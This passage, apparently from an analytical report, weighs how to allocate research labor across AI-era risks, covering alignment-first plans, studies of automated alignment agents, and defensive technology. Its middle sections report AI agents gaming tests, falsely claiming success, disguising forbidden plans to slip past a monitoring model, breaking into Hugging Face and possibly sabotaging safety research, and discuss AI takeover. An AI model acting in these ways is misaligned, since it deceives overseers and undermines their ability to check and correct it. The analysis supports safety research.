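A pandemic could kill far more people and still be recoverable in this sense, if enough farms, laboratories and governments kept working. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions without ending any major civilization. But *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) includes the example of a pandemic that reduces the survivors to subsistence, after which advanced civilization never returns. Someone who ranks risks by permanence would therefore direct biodefense labor at the few pathogens that could cause a collapse, even if others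 are more likely to appear.

The theft of a model's weights shows that an irreversible event doesn't always cause irreversible harm. No one can recall a stolen model because the thief can store many copies, as a regime could do to protect its AGI. But the harm may fade as defenders get better models and fix the flaws that the stolen one could exploit in cyberattacks. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, however, it stays dangerous until vaccines and other defenses catch up.

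Entrenched political power ranks much higher if AI enforces it. A dictatorship can end when its soldiers stop obeying, which may not happen if the soldiers are loyal machines. This applies whether the dictatorship began with an AI-enabled coup or with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles.

Loss of control to misaligned systems is perhaps the clearest case of an irreversible risk, because a system able to take power could also resist every attempt to correct it. If a weaker system escaped its developer, engineers might fix the problem within a week. MacAskill argues that AI systems would probably build a civilization of their own after a takeover, so the claim that the long-term future would be worse depends on a judgment about how good that civilization would be. He thinks most readers will judge it worse than a human one, but he sees no strong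 reason to trust that judgment while refusing to compare, say, a world led by the United States with one led by China.

### When the nearer risk is the repairable one

Suppose risk A is a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and payment systems for several weeks, and risk B is a permanent loss of control. As in the two-period model, 100 units of labor are available before A can happen and another 400 before B can. Society recovers from A, so B can still happen afterwards. Expected harm is therefore the natural measure, with A's harm set at 1 and B's at some multiple of it.

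| Early labor on A | Early labor on B | Risk A | Risk B | Expected harm if B is 10 times as bad | Expected harm if B is 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 7.4% | 0.37% | 0.11 | 3.74 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.1% | 0.22% | 0.14 | 2.34 |
| 0 | 100 | 20.0% | 0.13% | 0.21 | 1.55 |

Someone who works on the earliest risk first puts all the early labor on the cyberattack (A), while someone who prioritizes permanence puts it all on B and accepts a 20% chance of the cyberattack. The best allocation depends on how much worse B is. If B is less than about 20 times as bad as A, all the early labor should go to A. If it is more than about 148 times as bad, all of it should go to B. Between those values, a split is best.

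A permanent loss of control would surely be more than 148 times as bad as a few weeks without payment systems, so in this case early labor should go to B, the permanent risk. The result changes if labor grows faster. With 1,000 late units instead of 400, B would have to be about 8,100 times as bad before any early labor should go to it, and about 60,000 times as bad before all of it should, because late labor would reduce B so much that early labor could add little. This assumes that labor keeps halving the risk however much people add, which is optimistic for a problem as poorly understood as alignment.

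### Repairable disasters that weaken later defenses

This comparison treats the two risks as separate, but an early disaster can weaken the defenses against a later one, as in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' example of the runway collision. In the Fitch interview, Ord describes risk factors, which might never destroy humanity's potential by themselves but make other threats harder to handle. He guesses that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of this century's existential risk. He also thinks that climate change matters more as a strain on international cooperation than as a direct threat to human survival. A severe cyberattack could also be a risk factor if it led governments to shut down the AI systems doing safety work.

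The permanence rule can account for this if the allocator counts everything a disaster adds to the chance of a permanent loss, including the damage it does to later defenses. Even then, working directly on B can be better than working on A. Suppose the cyberattack, if it happens, cuts the later labor from 400 units to 100, and the allocator cares only about preventing B. Putting all the early labor on A leaves a 0.88% chance of B, while putting it all on B leaves 0.65%. Working on B does better here because the early work on B survives the cyberattack.

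The order reverses if today's agents are only half as effective on B as on A. Putting all the early labor on B then leaves a 1.07% chance of B, compared with the same 0.88% if it goes to A. Such a gap in effectiveness is a realistic possibility, since agents are better at finding software flaws than at research that depends on judgment. An allocator who cares only about permanent loss may therefore still have good reason to start with the cyberattack.

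### Permanence without a visible moment

The economic argument assumes that people know when they are about to commit themselves, as a planner does before construction begins. Slow changes in power and institutions may become permanent without any such moment. In that case, an allocator who waits for one will act too late.

Greaves describes a case she calls secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement organizes, hoping to overthrow it within a lifetime. AI has in fact made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Given its evidence, the resistance may rationally go on hoping forever. On most of the definitions Greaves considers, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when people discover that the regime is permanent. Lock-in escape velocity creates a similar difficulty, since the decisive period may look like an ordinary decade of stable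 government.

*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about the long run, which suggests a partial answer. Under this definition, people can look for lock-in before it is complete by checking whether voters can still remove a government, courts can still overrule it, and operators can still switch off the systems they depend on. Losing any one of these abilities would be a warning, even if nobody could prove that the loss was permanent. This work is mostly monitoring and preserving ways to reverse course, and it has to start early because waiting has no value when the information will arrive only after the commitment.

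Ranking risks by irreversibility produces false alarms. All constitutions entrench something, and MacAskill himself suggests that the American founders may have made liberal values last for an extremely long time. He also thinks that rival states might both gain from some AGI-enforced treaties. An allocator who treated every durable institution as a threat would oppose agreements that make catastrophe less likely.

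### Estimating permanence

It is hard to say how permanent a disaster would be. Greaves notes that if an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, nobody can be certain in advance which events would qualify. She prefers definitions based on expected value, which treat permanence as a matter of probability. For example, if a takeover has a 70% chance of lasting forever, and nearly all value is lost if it does, it destroys about 70% of the future's expected value. Greaves suggests 90% as the threshold for an existential catastrophe but considers 50% reasonable too, and this takeover would count only under the lower threshold.

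The evidence behind such probabilities is thin. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of that argument. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since argued in much more detail that permanent lock-in is possible, but an allocator can't infer from that how probable it is.

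One reply is that rough estimates may be enough, since the portfolio changes only when the comparison crosses a threshold. In the example above, suppose that a permanent loss would be 10,000 times as bad as the cyberattack, and ignore any harm from B if it is not permanent. If B has a 10% chance of being permanent, it is 1,000 times as bad as the cyberattack in expectation, and all the early labor should go to B. At 1%, B should still get about 80 of the 100 units. At 0.1%, all of them should go to the cyberattack. An estimate off by a factor of two or three would often leave the portfolio unchanged.

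The result is much more sensitive to the chance that the disaster that seems repairable is actually permanent. If the cyberattack (A) had even a 1% chance of leading to an equally permanent loss, perhaps by starting a war, its expected harm would rise from 1 to 101. B, with its 10% chance of being permanent, would then be only about 10 times as bad as A, and all the early labor should go to A. Raising the estimate for B from 10% to 100% would not move all of that labor back to B.

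## Alignment research first, 2022 onward

Loss of control to misaligned AI is among the hardest disasters to reverse, which is one reason to put alignment research first. Supporters also expect AI systems to do most of the other protective work in later years, such as designing vaccines, fixing software and monitoring treaties, and nobody can rely on that work if the systems have the wrong goals. This second reason would hold even if every disaster were reversible.

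### How alignment affects the other uses

In a variation on the two-period model, suppose 400 units of labor will be available in the second period, with an 80% chance that the systems supplying it will work faithfully. The expected useful labor is then 320 units. If 30 early units of alignment research raised that chance to 90%, the expected useful labor would rise to 360 units, a gain of 40 units for the 30 used, even before counting the harm that misaligned systems might do. These numbers are invented, and the gain would come too late to help against a disaster in the first period.

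Alignment matters most for AI work that people can't judge by its results until it may be too late, such as advice about a treaty or a system that one AI has built to monitor another. Vaccines and software patches are much easier to test. A clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works, whoever designed it. Engineers can test a patch, although one that passes may still contain a hidden weakness.

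In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also argues that if AI greatly accelerates the building of more capable AI while safety research still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time unless developers hold back. He therefore wants to reach what the alignment researcher Jan Leike called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

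Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. Humans could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP and then use its help. Building the MVP is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, so if the first route can succeed, the second can too. The second might also succeed where humans alone would fail, and Carlsmith thinks it is probably faster. But he accepts that even a great deal of expert-level research might not solve the problem.

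### OpenAI's plan and the 20% pledge

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted this approach in August 2022. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gives the goal as "a sufficiently aligned AI system that can help us solve all other alignment problems." Human researchers would gradually shift from doing most alignment research themselves to reviewing research done by AI. OpenAI assumed that reviewing research is much easier than doing it.

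That March, Leike, one of the plan's three authors, had acknowledged a problem with the idea. Experimental alignment research is mostly similar to other machine-learning research, so an AI that can do one can probably do the other. By the time AI contributed much to alignment, it might already be automating the work that makes AI more capable.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To check this process, the researchers planned to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods detected them.

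OpenAI also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." This was less than 20% of the compute the company would use over that period. If it had secured 100 units by July 2023 and went on to use 1,000 over the four years, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2% of the total. OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not just to the new team, since it expected many teams to contribute.

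In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing about six people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised compute. These people described only that team's allocation, so other OpenAI teams could have used some of the compute for alignment. Outsiders could have checked the pledge more easily if OpenAI had expressed it as a share of current use and reported that share regularly.

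### Problems with a score

Leike moved to Anthropic, where research on automating alignment continued. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, argue that alignment has many more promising directions than people to pursue them. They gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than they are.

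Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) scores a method 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, two areas the agents had not worked on. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The agents had probably exploited peculiarities of the small models and datasets they were given.

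Other work has used agents to correct bad behavior directly. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced failures such as political bias and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported a broader test. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, one at a time:

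- sycophancy;
- jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into giving harmful help;
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, or making claims that the model's source does not support;
- social bias;
- privacy violation;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
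- concealing uncertainty.

The models under repair were small ones with openly available weights. Each run had five stages:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five other agents, working in parallel, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.
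4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score is the fraction of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed three quarters of its gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions.

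The agents reduced all ten failures and, by Anthropic's account, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behavior beyond improving their scores on a particular test. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

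### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had 2.5 years of experience on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

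Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic treats this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and because the scores are noisy, it is partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. A few rounds of testing might have fixed some of those ideas.

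One of the published figures exaggerates the difference between agents and human researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

In a separate test, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that today's agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems. The agents still relied on human work, because both groups read the same published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used a single published technique. The agents were mainly good at refining known ideas quickly and cheaply.

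Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to OpenAI's original plan, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and used only about 2,400 examples. This is more encouraging than the earlier failure on Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace a developer's full alignment training.

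### Open-ended questions

Many alignment problems have no benchmark, and the evidence on those is much less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables differs from its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and money for computing. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

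The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But they made little progress on the questions, and the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Poor judgment explains much of the failure. The agents began with sensible hypotheses similar to the researchers' own, then abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

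Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. However, a rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test them.

The main agents in this study ran on Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used, so the two studies' results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model. An allocator can already use many agents on failures that someone has learned to measure, but should expect much less from them on questions where the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer.

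### Why alignment results are hard to check

A developer can usually train a model, run a benchmark and quickly find out whether a change has made the model more capable. Alignment research lacks a test this direct because it needs to know whether a powerful system would do something terrible if it had the chance, and nobody can safely give it that chance. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models or signals inside the system, and judge what these imply about how a powerful system would behave.

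*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes judgments of this kind as hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and it is hard to supervise if human judgment about the answer is systematically wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that such tasks could lead people to deploy a dangerous system they believe is safe, even if no AI has tried to sabotage the research.

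This could happen because individual studies contain mistakes that nobody notices, or because correct studies add up to a wrong conclusion. The second is easy to underestimate. If three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if there is even a 2% chance of a shared flaw that defeats all three tests, that chance rises to at least 2%, which is 20 times as high. AI researchers with the same weights and training data are likely to share such flaws.

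Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when AI does the work. Training that rewards human approval tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers can see. AI can also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in an evaluation. Current models also misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

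A mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a system that people can't withdraw, so the later experiments that eventually expose errors in most sciences may come too late. But developers can observe hallucination and sycophancy in ordinary use and correct them. Safety assessments are therefore hardest to check for the dangers cited as the reason to do alignment research first.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal proofs, because science has a good record of checking such work. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, since often people can only check it by thinking about it. He would automate experimental research first, then use it to develop and test better ways of evaluating conceptual research. He also notes that many commercial uses of AI have evaluation problems, so companies have strong reasons to solve them.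 But their solutions may come too late if AI can automate capability research before the wider evaluation problem is solved.

Human time limits AI research labor, and Anthropic expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from producing ideas to evaluating them. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones. A developer with thousands of agents and few good benchmarks would gain more from one more way to measure a serious failure than from another thousand agents working on existing benchmarks.

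### A speed-up to the power of 0.6

If alignment results are harder to check, AI should accelerate alignment research less than it accelerates capability research. A rough estimate of the difference comes from the alignment roadmap for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In one of the roadmap's estimates, Ryan Greenblatt, who also proposes there how to divide safety effort, assumes that

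*s* = *c*^0.6,

where *c* is how many times AI multiplies the labor going into AI research and development, and *s* is the corresponding speed-up for safety research.

| AI R&D speed-up | Safety speed-up | AI R&D speed-up divided by safety speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.9x | 1.6 |
| 6x | 2.9x | 2.0 |
| 10x | 4.0x | 2.5 |
| 15x | 5.1x | 3.0 |

Greenblatt expects safety research to go about three times as fast, on average, while the AI R&D speed-up rises from 3x to 15x. If the safety speed-up equals the AI R&D speed-up raised to the power of 0.4, a 15x speed-up in AI R&D would accelerate safety research only 3x. With an exponent of 0.8, it would accelerate safety research 8.7x. The exponent is Greenblatt's judgment, and he and his co-author call the roadmap a very rough draft. The exponent may be low because safety research is less well understood and harder to check than capability research.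 But safety research probably also depends more on labor and less on compute, so extra labor may help it more.

METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic can't serve as *c* in this formula, because it measures progress and *c* measures labor.

If the estimate is roughly right, safety research falls further behind capability research as AI improves, even though it also speeds up. At 15x, it would need about three times as much labor as before to keep pace, assuming doubling the labor doubles the output. The estimate also affects when to use lead time, the months by which a developer is ahead. A month of safety research at the 15x stage would accomplish as much as 2.6 months at the 3x stage. Waiting for the later stage is worthwhile only if the more capable systems are safe to use and the lead still exists.

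### Checking work that people could not do

A common objection to this approach is that only someone able to solve the alignment problem could recognize a correct solution. OpenAI's 2022 plan assumed that people could recognize a solution even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Carlsmith notes that anyone who thinks human researchers could eventually solve the problem already assumes that those researchers could recognize a solution. But he sees a weakness in this reply, because people usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and they may have no such assurance about an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

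AI could help with the reviewing, but the evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is mixed. AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own blind reviews. But they listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave all the flaws similar weight. Since both papers were bad, the results don't show whether the same reviewers would have recognized a good one.

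Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train AI for work that people are bad at judging. Scalable oversight improves the human judgment, for instance by breaking a hard question into parts that people can check. Generalization trains the AI on easier tasks in the hope that its good habits carry over to harder ones. Neither is ready, because people might check every part correctly and still combine the parts wrongly, and they can't directly observe whether good habits have carried over to tasks whose answers they can't judge. The objection therefore seems strong for conceptual research and for the final decision about whether a system is safe, but it is much weaker for the measured failures that agents already reduce.

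### Helpers with the wrong goals

The AI systems that do alignment research may be misaligned. They could sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly to keep people from discovering their misalignment. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So developers already have to guard against agents that exceed their instructions.

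The usual reply is that the early helpers do not need to be superintelligent. People can monitor a system of roughly expert ability, restrict what it can reach and compare its work with that of other models. Chen and colleagues had a monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 methods that their agents proposed, and it found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by luck. In eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

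This is useful evidence about careless or opportunistic agents, but less useful for a system determined to avoid detection, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to hide. The monitor also read the agents' written reasoning, which future models might not reveal so openly.

Errors could also pass from one generation to the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps people decide whether its successor is safe, so the whole plan depends on the first generation being trustworthy. If each of five decisions has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. This is a reason to spend alignment labor on the first generation that will do important safety work, while people can still check much of that work themselves.

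### Other people's AI

Even a complete solution to alignment would not stop people from misusing AI or building it unsafely. An AI that reliably pursues its user's goals could be more useful to a terrorist than an unreliable one. A careless competitor might still build a misaligned system, and a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model.

Alignment research does give some protection against these dangers. Jailbreaks and prompt injection were two of the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study, and models that resist them are harder to misuse. A developer can also publish its methods, as OpenAI promised in 2022 to do when it was safe. Competitors are likely to adopt them if they add little expense. But if the methods make models slower or less capable, a company in a close race has a strong reason to ignore them, and a malicious group will not use them.

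Another reply is that aligned AI can then help with vaccines, software security and enforcing rules on others. This repeats the original argument for alignment first, and timing limits it in the same way. If the binding risk is a biological attack next year, an AI that becomes trustworthy in three years will be too late to stop it. If people can check today's agents well enough to use them on biodefense now, alignment research does not have to come first. The case for giving alignment research most of the labor is strongest when misalignment is the binding risk, or when other protective work can wait until people can trust AI to help with it.

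## Defensive acceleration: the case for protective technology, 2023 onward

Protective technology can work even when other people's AI is misaligned or malicious. A sensor that detects a new virus works the same way whether the virus came from a farm, a terrorist or an AI system. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed developing such technology faster than technology that helps attackers. He called the strategy d/acc, usually read as defensive acceleration, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. Fortune (2023) described his essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted more enthusiasm for technology in general.

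### Protection without a trusted guardian

Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology is usually harmful. Life expectancy rose enormously over the past century despite two world wars. But he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up, because the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead to the right ones. Earlier writers on differential technological development, whom he credits, wanted the same. He also requires that protection not depend on trusting whoever is in charge.

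One reason to favor protective technology is that a powerful protector can become the danger. In *d/acc*, a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) argues that militaries are the most likely cause of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI, and that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. He also thinks people are freer where defense is easy. Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Similarly, a government has less reason to intrude on people's privacy if computers are hard to hack, and less reason to restrict their movements if vaccines arrive quickly.

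The follow-up essay considers what happens if people drop one part of the strategy. Decentralized acceleration without defense leaves attacking easy, so either a catastrophe happens or somebody offers protection and then stays in power permanently. Defense under central control fails if the center is the source of the risk. Defense without acceleration gives up the benefits of technology and lets whoever secretly keeps advancing get ahead. Buterin still holds similar views, and in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) he discusses "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away individual freedom.

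### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides protective technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and then divides each in two:

- Macro physical defense protects people and infrastructure on a large scale. He thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so he values ways of living without long supply chains more than missile defenses.
- Micro physical defense is mainly biological, such as vaccines and cleaner indoor air.
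- Cyber defense deals with attacks where reasonable people can easily agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet.
- Information defense deals with cases where they can't, such as misleading claims. One of his examples is Community Notes on Twitter, which adds a note to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

Biodefense and cyber hardening fit this scheme directly, and information defense overlaps with governance capacity. Laboratory security fits awkwardly because it stops thieves but also keeps the most capable models in a few hands. Buterin admits that classification is imperfect. He counts nuclear weapons as favoring offense and nuclear power as neutral, and a technology's role can change over time.

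Defensive acceleration matters for allocating research labor because one defense may reduce several risks. Buterin points out that an AI trying to take over would probably hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and human attackers use the same methods. Making computers harder to hack might therefore reduce the risks of both misuse and loss of control.

How much this should change a portfolio depends on the size of the second benefit. In the earlier example with a repairable cyberattack and a permanent loss of control 1,000 times as bad, all the early labor went to preventing the loss of control. Cyber hardening should get some of that labor only if an hour of it does more than about 85% as much to prevent loss of control as an hour of direct work. If the loss of control were 200 times as bad as the cyberattack, the threshold would be about 26%.

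### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how it changes as investment in a conflict grows. They modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws, using contest success functions, which give each side's chance of winning based on what both sides invest. In both models, extra investment favors offense when investment is low and defense when it is high, a pattern they call OD-scaling.

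An invented example, simpler than their models, shows how this can happen. A program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender each have the same chance, *q*, of finding any given flaw, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, so

chance of a successful attack = 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of a successful attack |
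|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

When neither the attacker nor the defender can find many flaws in software, attacks usually fail. Better tools help the attacker at first, but eventually the defender finds almost everything. An allocator who improves a flaw-finding tool and releases it to everyone could therefore make software less safe for a while, even if it ends up safer. The eventual benefit depends on both sides having equally good tools. If the attacker finds 99% of flaws and the defender only 90%, an attack succeeds about 65% of the time.

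Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, expects software to reach the safe end of this range, because developers can find the flaws before they release their code if good tools are openly available. He accepts that a superintelligent flaw-finder would be dangerous in the short term if only attackers had it, and acknowledges that he is more optimistic than many security experts. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result gives him some support, but they modeled only two kinds of conflict, and biological attacks may be different.

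A partial shift toward defense could leave two hostile states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage and worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they then have to arm heavily to deter attacks and any wars are large. When offense has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. The warning applies mostly to military technology, since terrorists and escaped AI systems don't face the same choices as states.

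### Changing the order in which capabilities arrive

The table also shows that a tool is worth much more if defenders get it first than if both sides get it together. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up can be valuable if it puts a protective capability ahead of the dangerous one it counters. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can also greatly change what a tool can do. They expect speed-ups of only weeks or months for commercially attractive tools, but perhaps many months or even years for neglected ones.

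Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in month 24 and the matching defense in month 27, with a 2% chance of catastrophe in each unprotected month. The total risk over the gap is about 5.9%. Bringing the defense forward by one month reduces this to 4.0%, and bringing it forward by three months removes it. A fourth month would only add a margin for error. So the same speed-up is worth more when the dangerous capability would have arrived only slightly before the defense.

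But a defense doesn't protect anyone until people use it. If hospitals and companies need nine more months to adopt the new tool, the gap is 12 months and the risk is about 21.5%. Developing the tool three months sooner would reduce the risk to 16.6%, while cutting the adoption time from nine months to three would reduce it to about 11.4%, without any improvement in the technology. The argument about reordering capabilities is therefore strongest for defenses that people can deploy quickly or have prepared in advance to deploy.

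### Four levers

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt focus mainly on three kinds of AI tools: tools that help people understand what is happening, tools that help them coordinate, and tools aimed at a particular risk. They describe four ways to speed up their development.

- Improve the data. People can collect examples of good work, including the working notes that researchers usually throw away, and build ways to grade a tool's performance. A good benchmark allows fast automated training and gives developers a target.
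- Build scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it do a particular job, and make other improvements after its main training. The next model may make this work obsolete, but it is still worthwhile if the improvement comes during a critical period.
- Influence the allocation of compute. As AI does more research and development, whoever assigns the compute will increasingly determine which applications advance.
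- Remove barriers to adoption that have nothing to do with AI. A tool may need a better interface, a trusted brand, stronger privacy protection or an institution that is ready to use it.

For a developer with thousands of agents, compute is the most direct lever. A charity with little compute may do better to build a benchmark, which could influence how others use their agents. The data lever may also ease the shortage of good tests in alignment research.

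Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think "perhaps around 30%" of people in the existential risk field should focus on accelerating these tools now. They expect that more than half could reasonably work on related projects once the tools become very important. Their main reason is that people who improve such tools may direct AI labor that far exceeds the work they could do themselves. They also think the area is neglected and that many people can work on it in parallel, while people in political work tend to compete for a few influential positions.

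The 30% is a guess about people, not derived from a model, and it is not a recommended share of AI research labor. It also covers more than defense against misuse, because their list of useful tools includes automated alignment research. Someone allocating that labor could therefore follow their advice and still put alignment first.

### Would someone build the tools anyway?

Companies already have good reasons to build some protective tools. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, promoted a startup program for defensive technology alongside its interview with Buterin. The program pays founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000, so its backers presumably expect some of the companies to make money. If a company would have released a tool in eight months and a charity helps release it in five, the charity has sped up the release by three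 months and shouldn't take credit for everything the tool does.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers this problem in more detail, including the risks that charitable spending may displace commercial spending and that cheaper AI may soon make the work easy to reproduce. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that the market may take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough to matter. They suggest choosing tools that companies have little reason to build, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. They also prefer projects that produce results sooner, because of the nearsightedness that Ord described.

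Buterin argues that the gap exists because many protective technologies are public goods, which benefit people who don't pay for them. A company that filters its office air also protects the people its workers meet on the way home, but it gets nothing for that. He wants better ways to fund open technology of this kind. An allocator could start by asking who benefits from a defense and who would have to pay for it, since the market is most likely to neglect defenses that mainly benefit people other than the buyer.

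Protective work could also speed up AI in general. According to the appendices, this effect is probably very small for tools such as automated negotiation, which have little to do with AI development. It may be larger for automated research, since progress in one field can carry over to others. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would compare the benefit of having the tool sooner with the benefit of the extra preparation time people would have without it. They do not give a general answer because people disagree about how bad faster AI progress would be.

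### When a protective tool helps attackers

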